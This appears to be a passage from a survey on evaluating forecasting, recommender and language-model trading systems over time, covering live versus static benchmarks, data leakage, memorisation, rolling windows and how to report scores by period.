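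Even very small leaks of future information can change the result of a backtest, which replays a trading strategy on past prices. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule on American shares: buy for one day after good earnings news, and bet on a fall after bad news. Backtests often match news to prices by calendar date, and with this method the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang made each headline available only at its time of publication and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed for the day. This error can't occur in a live test, where a headline can't be used before it is published.

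Developers can still tune their models to a live benchmark's data sources, and models that join at different times are tested on different periods. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores a new model only on outcomes that appear after it joins. The new model's average score may then cover a calm month while an older model's average includes a turbulent one, so the benchmark also compares each pair of models on only the forecasts that both made.

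The main drawback of a live benchmark is its short history, because it starts with no results and can't collect live results for past dates. Wang points out that a model released next year can never trade live on the days that today's leaderboard covers. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live trading benchmark that had run for two months, and *LiveMACE* (2026) covers about 30 days.

Testing models on many cases doesn't make up for testing them on only a few dates. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) has models forecast four kinds of activity in 400 popular software projects on GitHub. Its first leaderboard runs to 12 February 2026, but the hourly forecasts began only on 8 February, so the hourly results cover hundreds of projects over at most five days. Garza and colleagues expect the ranking to shift as more results arrive.

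### Static and live rankings of forecasting models

LiveHouse-TS, the benchmark from Wen and colleagues, compares twelve models on public data such as river flow, wave heights, the Bitcoin price and views of a Wikipedia article. Eight are foundation models pretrained on many time series, and four are classical statistical methods. The main results cover June 2026 and the ten data streams that had no gaps.

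The benchmark uses RMSE for single-value forecasts and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for forecasts that give a range of possible values. CRPS is higher when the range is too wide or in the wrong place, so lower is better. For a single-value forecast, it equals the absolute error.

Wen and colleagues compared their CRPS ranking of the foundation models with those of three static benchmarks, which use fixed historical data. All three benchmarks put Chronos-2 first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. These were the three worst foundation models in the live results. The table gives each model's average rank among all twelve in June.

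| Foundation model | Average rank by RMSE | Average rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.80 | 4.70 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 3.15 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 7.10 | 3.90 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that only live testing reveals a kind of robustness that static benchmarks miss. But the models that led the static benchmarks also led the live test when scored by RMSE. RMSE and the other metric rank most pairs of models in opposite order on the same month of data (Kendall's tau = −0.64).

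Some of the CRPS values are hard to believe. On Bitcoin, Chronos-2 scored 0.112 and Moirai-2.0 scored 0.008, although their central forecasts missed by similar amounts, 1.0% and 0.8% of the price. Judging by their size, the scores appear to be fractions of the price. If so, a forecast spread evenly around the correct price would have to run from a third of that price to five-thirds of it to score 0.112, which is implausibly wide for a 24-hour forecast.

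The twelve models also fall into two groups. On Bitcoin, the flow of the Potomac river and the temperature at San Francisco airport, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and all four classical methods have a CRPS at least five times that of any of the other five models. The percentage errors show no such gap. At the airport, the standard deviation of the squared errors over time is between 25.7 and 27.4 for the seven models in the first group, and between 0.7 and 3.9 for the second. Seven methods this different would probably not agree so closely unless a few very bad cases affected all of them and none of the other five. The benchmark may therefore have scored the two groups on different cases, or calculated their scores differently.

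The live reversal is weak evidence of a change over time until someone rules this out. A live test by Garza and colleagues gives another reason for doubt, because TimesFM-2.5 had the best CRPS of the eleven models tested.

### Four leaders in four weeks

Wen and colleagues also ranked the twelve models by CRPS in each of the four weeks from 29 June to 26 July 2026. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS each ranked first for one week. They take this as evidence that no model can stay first for long.

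These results are hard to reconcile with those for June. Three of the four weekly leaders had been the worst foundation models in June by the same metric, and Moirai-2.0, the clear winner that month, didn't lead in any of the four weeks. The rankings could have changed that much within days, but a difference in how the benchmark calculated the two sets of scores would be a simpler explanation.

Even if the weekly rankings are correct, four weeks are too few to separate change from chance. Suppose the eight foundation models were equally good and luck alone picked each week's winner. The chance of four different winners would be

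(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / 8⁴ = 0.41.

Comparing two models at a time doesn't help much. If two models are equally good, one of them will win all four weeks 12.5% of the time, so four straight wins don't meet the usual 5% standard. Six are needed (2/2⁶ = 3.1%). To show a reversal this way, one model would have to win six weeks in a row and the other the next six. The test would need to be even stricter if the researcher chose the dividing date after looking at the results.

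Each week contains many forecasts, but they share the same weather and news, so their errors aren't independent. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of automated traders, therefore uses the market day, never the single trade, as its unit of evidence. The weekly loss differences between models would still be more informative than the ranks.

A longer record would also include other seasons. Four weeks in July provide no evidence about which model handles winter storms best.

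### New versions of old data

Rankings barely change when researchers replace the test items but keep the period they come from. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took stretches of real data from GIFT-Eval, one of the three static benchmarks above, and exaggerated one feature of each by a random amount, for example by making its trend steeper. They discarded versions that no longer resembled real data and repeated the process with ten random seeds.

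For short forecasts, the Spearman correlation between the rankings from any two seeds averaged 0.987, equivalent to one or two swaps between neighbouring models. For medium and long forecasts, the ranking never changed. Scores were nearly as stable. On short forecasts, a new seed typically changed a model's error (relative to a naive forecast) by about 0.005, while average errors ranged from 1.29 for the most accurate foundation models to 1.41 for the least accurate.

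This result doesn't contradict the weekly changes in LiveHouse-TS, because the two studies changed different things. A new seed changes how much steeper a trend becomes, but the underlying data still come from the same past events. The result is good evidence that a ranking on a large benchmark doesn't depend on a lucky draw of perturbations, but it provides no evidence about how models will rank on next year's data.

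Changing the task had a larger effect than changing the seed. Toto 2.0's average rank across the eight features worsened from 2.1 for short forecasts to 5.4 for long ones. If a service gradually needed longer forecasts, the ranking of its models could change even if the models and data sources stayed the same.

Language-model agents are less consistent than forecasting models, because the same agent can act differently each time it runs. *Business Arena* (2026) had 15 models each run a simulated business ten times, in the same world with the same settings. It then split each model's runs at random into two sets of five and ranked the models on each set. Across many such splits, the two rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.898, and the same three models took the top places in 98.7% of the splits. A correlation of 0.9 between agent rankings from January and June could therefore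 arise even if nothing had changed.

### Why a language model's score changes

A language model can score lower on this year's test than on last year's because it had already seen last year's questions, because the new questions are harder, or because the company that runs it has changed the model without changing its name. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench address the first problem by regularly adding questions, so evaluators can use only those published after a model's training. A lower score on the new questions doesn't by itself show that the model had memorised the old ones, since the new questions may be harder.

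Wang found direct evidence of memory. He asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements and got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Forecasting skill can't explain the 0.69 correlation, since the model had nothing to forecast from. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55.

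Memory doesn't always raise the score, though. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model called Step-3.5-Flash trade Chinese shares using only prices and figures calculated from them. When they showed it the real share codes, it recommended buying one company as a "defensive blue-chip", a description it can't have got from the prices, but it declined to trade in all 25 trials when they hid the codes and gave it the same numbers. The model's memory clearly affected its trades, but in the main version of the test the median return was no better with real names and dates (−2.1%) than without them (−1.8%).

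Test difficulty can change much more than this. Zhu and colleagues used ten test periods of about 43 trading days each. The main index of large Chinese companies fell by 6.5% in one and rose by 24.3% in another. Anyone who held the index would have appeared to improve by 31 percentage points between the two.

A second model can help separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty, much as BM25 serves as a reference in LongEval. In an invented example, model M scores 65% on questions from 2025, which it may have seen, and 50% on questions from 2026, which it can't have seen. An older model, N, saw neither set and scores 50% and 42%. N's 8-point fall suggests that the 2026 questions are harder. M fell 15 points, so about 7 of those points may be due to exposure. This assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if M is much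 better than N. Several older models would give a more reliable estimate.

Neither comparison helps if the model has changed. Many live benchmarks query models that run on their owners' computers, as LiveHouse-TS does for models from outside groups. LiveHouse-TS records which model identifier produced each forecast but never downloads the model, so the effect of an unannounced update would look like a response to new data. Garza and colleagues avoid this problem by including only foundation models that anyone can download.

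The best way to check whether a model that nobody can download has changed is to repeat an identical test at intervals. Wang's benchmark suits this because its market data never change and each record identifies the exact files used. But the test needs many runs, because two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If returns are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. With ten runs in March and ten in September, the standard error of the difference in average return is 4.6 × √(2/10) = 2.1 points. An update that changed the model's average return by less than about 4 points would probably go unnoticed.

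The software and fees around a model can change too. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, the platform's fee rose from 0.045% of each purchase or sale to 0.145%, then fell to 0.055%. An agent making the same trades would have earned less while the fee was at its highest. In one of the paper's tests, 14.9% of the agents' requests to outside tools failed even though the system logged them as delivered. Fixing those tools could raise every agent's score without any change to a language model.

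### New agents on a fixed set of tasks

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether part of a benchmark could rank new agents as well as the whole benchmark does. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and controls when it retries. The longest record came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. It launched in October 2025 with 50 agents, and 51 more joined over the next 3.5 months.

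Each time a new agent arrived, Ndzomga selected the tasks that earlier agents had solved 30% to 70% of the time and used the new agent's results on them to predict its place in the full ranking. The rank correlation between predicted and actual places was 0.921. Elsewhere he reports 0.975 for this rule on Terminal-Bench, so 0.921 may be an average over several rules.

The study shows that a small set of tasks, chosen from old results, ranked newer agents in nearly the same order as the full set did. This isn't evidence that agents keep their order over time, because the 89 tasks stayed the same and the study didn't test the early agents again later.

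Some of that agreement arises because the selected tasks are also part of the full benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the rule selected 39 of the 89 tasks, and these had an average correlation of 0.980 across several kinds of test. Random sets of 39 tasks had the same average. The rule was more useful on some of the other seven benchmarks, where random selection was less reliable.

The study also supports distinguishing score levels from rankings. Across the benchmarks, the best selection methods had an average rank correlation of 0.95 when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time and 0.90 when he predicted later agents from earlier ones. The share of score variation that these methods explained fell further, from 0.90 to 0.71.

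Ndzomga warns that a large jump in capability could make the selected tasks useless. A task separates good agents from bad ones best when about half of them solve it. Its information about ability is proportional to

p(1 − p),

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. At p = 0.5 this is 0.25. If a new generation of models raises p to 0.95, it drops to 0.0475, less than a fifth as much. Meanwhile, tasks that the rule had left out as too hard may have become the most informative ones. He attributes the stable result to gradual improvement during the 3.5 months and recommends running the full benchmark again whenever pass rates suddenly rise.

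### Trading tests over longer periods

When researchers extended some short tests of language-model trading, most of the early advantages didn't last. In FinMem and FinAgent, a language model decides each day whether to buy, hold or sell a share. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier test that ran from October 2022 to April 2023, then extended it to 2004 to 2024, or as much of that period as each share had existed.

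The table shows Sharpe ratios, which divide the yearly return above a safe interest rate by the volatility of the returns. A higher ratio is better. ARIMA is a classical forecasting method. Both language-model systems used GPT-4o-mini in the six-month test.

| Strategy | Tesla, six months | Tesla, long test | Netflix, six months | Netflix, long test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 0.93 | 0.64 | 1.70 | 0.29 |
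| FinAgent | 1.39 | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| Buy and hold | −0.34 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| ARIMA | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.16 | 0.66 |

In the six-month test, FinMem beat buying and holding on both Tesla and Netflix shares. In the long test, it matched buying and holding on Tesla and fell far behind on Netflix. ARIMA trailed FinMem on both shares in the six-month test but beat it on both in the long test. The language-model systems still had higher average yearly returns on Tesla (60% for FinAgent and 42% for FinMem) than buying and holding (38%), but with more risk per unit of return than ARIMA.

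The original test used famous companies that had done well, so Li and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing shares. On 91 randomly chosen shares, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. On shares with strong recent gains, FinAgent returned 14.0% a year, the most of any strategy, but its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, against 0.38 for buying and holding.

Leakage is unlikely to explain the poor long-term results. Wang notes that language models' training data covers most of those years, which should have improved their results if it had any effect.

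The early results were weak evidence from the start. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√(number of years), or about 1.4 for a six-month test, which is larger than FinMem's lead over buying and holding Tesla. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need about 15 years of results to be distinguishable from one with a ratio of zero. No live benchmark of language models has existed for anywhere near that long.

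Running each model only once adds further noise. Wang's results imply a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so if six equally good models each ran once, the best would finish about 12 points above the worst on average. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) reports that success on ordinary language-model tests didn't carry over to live trading, but its live test lasted only 50 days, so chance alone could hide a real connection.

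The ranking of trading agents can also reverse because the market does, even if the agents don't change. In the 91 runs that Wang analysed, general market movements and broad investing styles explained a median of 78% of the return, and no run showed a significant ability to pick shares. Suppose agents P and Q have no skill. P keeps 90% of its money in an index fund of American shares and Q keeps 60%, with the rest in cash that earns nothing. The index fund in Wang's data rose by 12.1% between January and November 2026, so P would have gained 10.9% and Q 7.3%. In 2022 the fund lost 18.6%, so P would have lost 16.7% and Q 11.2%.

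Zhu and colleagues found a similar result for ten language models over 548 trading days in China. After they removed the effects of the market and of investment style, skill at picking shares was close to zero for one model and negative for the other nine. The models' ranking by total return is therefore better evidence of which risks they took than of which would do best in a different market.

For forecasts of political and other events, the evidence on longer periods is more limited. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' probabilities with market prices, includes a simulation in which each agent's skill stays constant. Groups of better and worse agents became clearly distinct after about 30 rounds, which would be seven months if a round took a week. This figure estimates how long chance can obscure a fixed ranking. If the agents' relative skill changed during those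 months, even 30 rounds might not be enough to distinguish them.

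## Whether scoring by period picks the better model for the future

Rankings could change often but unpredictably. Monthly scores would then describe the past better but wouldn't help anyone choose a model for the future. To find out whether they help, researchers have to choose some models by scores that account for time and others by scores that ignore it, then compare how the chosen models perform later. Few researchers have done this, and the benefit they found depends on the data.

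### Offline scores and live clicks

In *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023) tested whether the version of a recommender with the best offline recall also had the highest click rate. They used live recommenders at five businesses: three shops (selling alcohol, pet supplies and fashion), a wholesaler of African goods, and a video-streaming service. At each one, they deployed five versions of a nearest-neighbour algorithm, divided the users equally among them, and measured clicks for 18 days.

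In the usual offline test, the evaluator hides one of a user's items, and the model predicts it from all the others, including ones the user chose later. In the time-aware version, the model gets only the items the user chose before the hidden one. Kasalický and colleagues also tried giving less credit for recommending popular items, by dividing each hit by the item's popularity raised to the power β. With β = 0.3, if one item is 100 times as popular as another, a hit on it counts about a quarter as much as a hit on the other.

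The version that scored best offline was also the best online in 12.86% of comparisons under the usual test, and in 34.29% with earlier items only and β = 0.3. A random choice among five versions would be right 20% of the time.

These percentages match 9 and 24 out of 70 comparisons, presumably because there were five services and 14 lengths of recommendation list. But each service has only one online winner, so its 14 comparisons largely repeat the same test. Averaged across list lengths, the usual score identified the winner for 0.6 services out of five and the adjusted score for 1.7. Random guesses would get at least two of the five right 26% of the time. Kasalický and colleagues also picked the best of 42 settings after they had the live results, so the improvement could easily be luck. Their time-aware test also gives one number for the whole record, so it isn't a test of scoring by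 period.

The version that performs best in a live test can also change, so the best over 18 days may not be the best over a year. *Online and Offline Evaluations of Collaborative Filtering and Content Based Recommender Systems* (2024) recommends repeating live comparisons continuously, partly because users may come to trust a recommender more over time.

Offline and online results agreed much better at the German shop OTTO. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained one model with an adjustable balance between getting clicks and orders. They gave five random groups of users different settings and showed them 26.5 million recommendations in total over two weeks. A setting with 1% higher offline recall got about 0.9% more clicks, but about 0.2% fewer orders per click. Recall therefore predicted which settings would get the most clicks, but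 put them in roughly the wrong order for orders per click.

The figures are less certain than the published intervals suggest, because the analysis treated every impression as independent even though many came from the same users. Wilm and Normann used a chronological split for the offline scores but didn't compare it with a random one, so their result doesn't show that the chronological split made the scores better. It does support using offline scores to predict the next two weeks.

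### Past average or next period

Smetanina distinguishes choosing the forecasting model with the better average past performance from choosing the one with the higher estimated probability of having the smaller error in the next period. The two choices are often the same, but they can differ when a model that did worse over the whole record has recently done better.

In the straight-line version of Beel's example, B averages 0.68 over the full year and A averages 0.52, but over the last three months A averages 0.83 and B 0.56. If both trends continue, A will score 0.97 in month thirteen and B 0.50. In that case, the three-month average picks the right model but underestimates A's lead.

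Smetanina doesn't recommend one method over the other. The next-period estimate is noisier and can change with the sample. Someone who doesn't want to switch models every period may also prefer the model with the better long-run average. The fluctuation test doesn't settle the choice either, because it identifies which model was better at some point in the past.

The model that is more likely to have the lower error in the next period can still have the higher expected error. Suppose that each month, model A has a 90% chance of an error 0.01 lower than model B's and a 10% chance of an error 0.20 higher. A will probably do better next month, but its expected error is 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.011 higher than B's. Smetanina predicts only which model will do better, because the size of the difference depends on how the forecaster measures loss. Someone who bears the consequences of the errors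 should also estimate their size.

Rossi considers local measures of performance more suitable than averages when conditions are unstable. But Rossi also cites Ng and Wright, who found that the predictors that would have helped during the 2007–09 recession differed from those that helped in normal times. A forecaster who chose a model in late 2007 by its results over the previous few years would have been relying on results from normal times.

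### How far back to look

An evaluator can also choose a model by its average over a rolling window of the latest periods. A long window averages out more noise, but it also includes older results that may no longer apply, which introduces bias. Suppose the true gap between two models changes by Δ each month, and chance adds an error with standard deviation s to each month's measured gap. If the evaluator uses the average of the last k months to predict next month's gap, then

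expected squared error = (Δ(k + 1)/2)² + s²/k.

The first term is the bias, which arises because the middle of the window is (k + 1)/2 months before next month. The second term is the noise. The table gives the square root of their sum for s = 0.05.

| Window | Gap changes by 0.01 a month | Gap changes by 0.001 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 3 months | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| 12 months | 0.067 | 0.016 |

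The best window is three months for the faster change and about 17 months for the slower one. Nobody knows the rate of change in advance, so *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) presents a method that chooses the window from the data. For each window length, the method estimates the noise and checks whether the window's average differs from those of shorter windows by more than noise would explain. If it does, the older data are probably out of date. The method then chooses the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise. Han and colleagues compare two models by applying the method to their loss differences, and they use a knockout tournament to choose among more than two.

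The researchers tested this on two real tasks: estimating the weekly share of machine-learning preprints on deep learning, and predicting the prices of flats in Dubai each month. In each period, they selected one of several models by its validation scores over a window of time and measured its error on separate test data.

| Scores used to select the model | Preprints, excess error (× 0.001) | Flats, mean squared error |
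|---|---|---|
| Latest period only | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| Last 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| Last 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| Last 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| Whole record | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Window chosen from the data | 2.4 | 0.071 |

For the flats, choosing the model by its score on the last four months instead of the whole record cut the error by 27%. For the preprints, choosing by the latest week alone gave 3.5 times the error of choosing by the whole record, because each week had only five validation cases and the share changed slowly. The automatic method, which doesn't require knowing in advance which window suits a task, did reasonably well on both.

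This experiment is among the most direct evidence that recent scores can lead to better or worse choices of model. However, its test cases came from the same week or month as the newest validation cases, so it shows how to find the best model for the current period. The next period may be harder to predict.

Exponential down-weighting avoids a sharp cut-off by multiplying a period's weight by a constant λ for each period of age. With λ = 0.7, last month counts 70% as much as this month, and the month before counts 49%. Over a long record, the average age of the data is λ/(1 − λ) periods, and the weighted score is as noisy as a plain average over (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) periods. With λ = 0.7, the average age is 2.3 periods and the noise is that of 5.7 periods. With λ = 0.9, the figures are 9 and 19. The evaluator's choice of λ can decide which model scores higher. Over Beel's twelve months, B still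 leads by 0.04 with λ = 0.9, but A leads by 0.16 with λ = 0.7.

Forecast combination avoids having to choose, by averaging the models' predictions. If two unbiased models have error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and their errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of the averaged prediction is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4.

Suppose A's variance is 1 and B's is 2 for half a year, then the variances swap for the other half, and ρ is 0.8 throughout. The combination has a variance of 1.32 all year. Either model alone averages 1.5, while always choosing the better one would give 1. Combining thus offers some protection against an unpredictable reversal. It works less well when one model is consistently much worse. With variances of 1 and 4, the combination's variance is 2.05, about twice that of the better model. Combining also requires running both models.

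### When recent months mislead

When performance varies by season, scores from a recent window can be worse than a full-year average for choosing the next model. Suppose that every year recommender P scores 0.04 higher than Q from January to September, and Q scores 0.06 higher than P from October to December. P is ahead by an average of 0.015 over the year. At the end of December, choosing by the last three months would pick Q, but P will be better for the next nine months.

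Choosing again every month with a three-month window reacts too late. It selects Q in January and February, when P is better, and P in October and November, when Q is better. Over the year, this does slightly worse than always using P. Choosing the model that scored better in the same month of the previous year would be right every time and would raise the average score by 0.015 compared with always using P. But this works only if the pattern repeats, and each choice depends on a single month of data, so noise can easily lead to the wrong model.

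Real datasets contain such cycles. Cai and Ye found weekly cycles in TabReD's cooking-time and delivery-time data and a yearly cycle in its weather data. Han and colleagues leave seasonal patterns to future research, so their method could make the same mistake in January as a fixed three-month window.

### Choosing the validation period

When developers tune settings on a validation set, they already use earlier scores to choose a model for later use. *Time to Split* compares several ways to build that set. The study trained 320 versions of three recommenders on eight datasets and checked how well their validation rankings matched their rankings in a later test period.

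The average Kendall's tau was 0.79 when the validation set was the period just before the test, 0.75 when it contained each user's last action before the test period, and 0.74 when it contained the histories of randomly chosen users. Validating on the recent period therefore put about 10% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% or 13% for the alternatives. This small advantage nearly disappeared when the test covered all of each user's later choices instead of only the last one. On Amazon Beauty, both alternatives did better than the recent period.

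The study also found that a common cut-off date isn't enough to make a test realistic. It treated the average score over all choices after the cut-off as the most realistic. Testing only each user's last choice after the cut-off gave a tau of 0.83 with this average, compared with 0.71 for the split that ignores the common date. But testing only each user's first choice gave a tau of 0.62. That choice often follows a long break, which makes it unusually hard to predict.

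Holding back the latest data for validation also has a drawback, because the model can't learn from it. Cai and Ye measured this effect separately from that of an unrepresentative validation set. In tests of three models on TabReD's eight tables, moving the training data closer to the test period improved performance by an average of 1.62%, while making the validation set more representative improved it by 0.59%.

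They then tried training on the newest data and validating on the oldest. Across 11 models, this improved performance by an average of 2.18% over TabReD's original method, almost the same as choosing validation rows at random (2.17%). Results also varied less from run to run than with random validation. TabM, which combines many neural networks, had the best average rank with random validation, but CatBoost, which uses decision trees, had the best when the oldest data was used for validation.

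A developer can choose a model on the most recent period and then retrain it on all the data, including that period. In *Time to Split*, retraining this way raised one model's nDCG on Amazon Beauty from 0.022 to 0.040. The model rankings before and after retraining had a Kendall's tau of 0.6 to 0.9. A tau of 0.6 means a fifth of the model pairs switched order, though the study describes these results as strong consistency.

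### Shorter training windows

Training only on recent data can also change the ranking. Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals (2022), in *Are We Forgetting Something?*, tested up to seven recommender algorithms on three retail and two news datasets. They trained each algorithm on all the earlier data and, separately, on only a recent window, whose length they chose using a validation period.

| Dataset | Days of data | Best with all data | Best with chosen windows | Kendall's tau |
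|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIL | 98 | Sequential rules | Sequential rules | 1.00 |
| Yoochoose (retail) | 182 | Sequential rules | Sequential rules | 1.00 |
| CosmeticsShop (retail) | 152 | Sequential rules | Sequential rules | 1.00 |
| NEWS | 7 | GRU4Rec (neural network) | Nearest neighbours with fading | −0.43 |
| Adressa (news) | 7 | GRU4Rec (neural network) | Most popular | −0.71 |

Sequential rules recommend items that other users viewed after the item the current user has just viewed. The nearest-neighbour method in the table gives less weight to a user's older views.

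On Adressa, the algorithm that recommends the most popular articles moved from last place to first when it counted only the last hour's views, and its nDCG rose from 0.004 to 0.126. News goes out of date within hours, so a simple algorithm with fresh data beat more complex ones. In the shops, products stayed relevant for much longer and the ranking didn't change.

Choosing a window by past scores didn't always help. GRU4Rec did worse with its chosen window than with all the data on three of the four datasets where Verachtert and colleagues tested it. They suggest this was because the model trained too slowly for them to try enough settings. They used only one test period per dataset, which was half a day for each news site, so the new rankings might not hold in another period.

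Two live tests on news sites support the method for lists of popular articles. On the first site, engineers had been using a three-hour window, but offline tests favoured one hour. Switching to one hour raised the click rate by 7% over three days, close to the 10% improvement in the offline tests. On the second site, a two-hour window got 7% to 8% more clicks than windows of six or ten hours over two weeks. This is better evidence than the comparison by Kasalický and colleagues, because Verachtert and colleagues chose the windows before the live tests. But the live tests compared only versions of the popularity algorithm, so they don't show whether it also beats GRU4Rec on a live site.

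### Stability and plasticity

If a service retrains its model regularly, an evaluator may want to know how well the model learns new patterns and whether it forgets old ones. Lavoura and colleagues measure these as plasticity and stability. They train one model on the first period and another on both periods, then test each on held-back cases from both. With M(i, j) again standing for the score on period j of a model trained up to the end of period i,

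stability = 1 − (M(1, 1) − M(2, 1))

plasticity = M(2, 2) − M(1, 2).

A stability of 1 means that retraining left performance on the old cases unchanged. In the experiment with relabelled Goodreads books, stability was 1.038 for the nearest-neighbour method, 1.008 for the neural network and 0.989 for matrix factorisation. The nearest-neighbour method, the most stable of the three, also had the lowest plasticity.

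Lavoura and colleagues expected retraining to worsen performance on the old cases, but performance improved for two of the three algorithms. Temporal leakage may be part of the reason, because the retrained model learns from what the same users did after the first-year test cases. The researchers acknowledge this problem and are working on a version without it.

Plasticity alone is also a poor basis for choosing a model, because it measures only improvement. A model that rises from 0.05 to 0.30 has more plasticity than one that rises from 0.25 to 0.45, although the second scores higher after retraining. Lavoura and colleagues haven't yet tested whether either measure predicts which algorithm will do better after a natural change.

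### What to report

If an evaluator publishes scores by period, readers can apply the window or weights that suit their purpose. The table gives invented accuracy scores for two models on 2,000 test cases per quarter. Both models are tested on the same cases, and in 10% of cases one model is right and the other is wrong.

| Test period | A | B | A − B | 95% interval for A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
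| January–March 2025 | 0.780 | 0.810 | −0.030 | −0.044 to −0.016 |
| April–June 2025 | 0.785 | 0.800 | −0.015 | −0.029 to −0.001 |
| July–September 2025 | 0.790 | 0.785 | +0.005 | −0.009 to +0.019 |
| October–December 2025 | 0.795 | 0.770 | +0.025 | +0.011 to +0.039 |
| Whole year | 0.788 | 0.791 | −0.004 | −0.011 to +0.003 |

A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that the models are about equally good. The quarterly rows show that B was better in the first half of the year and A was better by the end.

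The report should give the dates of the training, validation and test data. Mancino and colleagues note that a chronological split represents real use best when the same time cutoff also applies to the model's input features, the items it can recommend, data preparation and any model updates. The report should therefore say whether each of these used information from after the cutoff.

An evaluation that scores models by period should also give the length of each period and the weights in any average, because these can change which model ranks first. In *Time-aware Evaluation of Cumulative Citation Recommendation Systems*, Dietz, Dalton and Balog (2013) rescored systems that search a stream of news and web pages for documents about 29 Wikipedia subjects. Over the whole test period, the system from team UvA came first with 0.512 and CWI's came fourth with 0.454. When they averaged daily scores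 instead, CWI led by 0.621 to 0.619. When they gave more weight to days with more relevant documents, UvA led again, by 0.640 to 0.631. A lead of 0.002 could easily be chance, but a researcher who tried all three methods could have published whichever result they liked. It's best to fix the periods and weights before computing any scores.

Each score needs a confidence interval, and so does each paired difference between the models on the same cases. The accuracies in the table have 95% intervals of about ±0.018. From those intervals alone, a reader couldn't tell that B's lead in the second quarter was probably real.

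The number of crossings is useful only when compared with the number expected by chance. To estimate that number, an evaluator can repeatedly shuffle the test cases among the periods, keeping both models' results for each case together, and count the crossings after each shuffle. The table has one crossing, between the second and third quarters. The intervals are entirely on one side of zero in the first two quarters and entirely on the other side in the last, so this crossing is unlikely to be noise.

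Finally, the report should state how often the developers retrain each model, how much past data they use, and when they retune its settings. Someone who plans to install A once and leave it unchanged needs scores from a frozen version of A.
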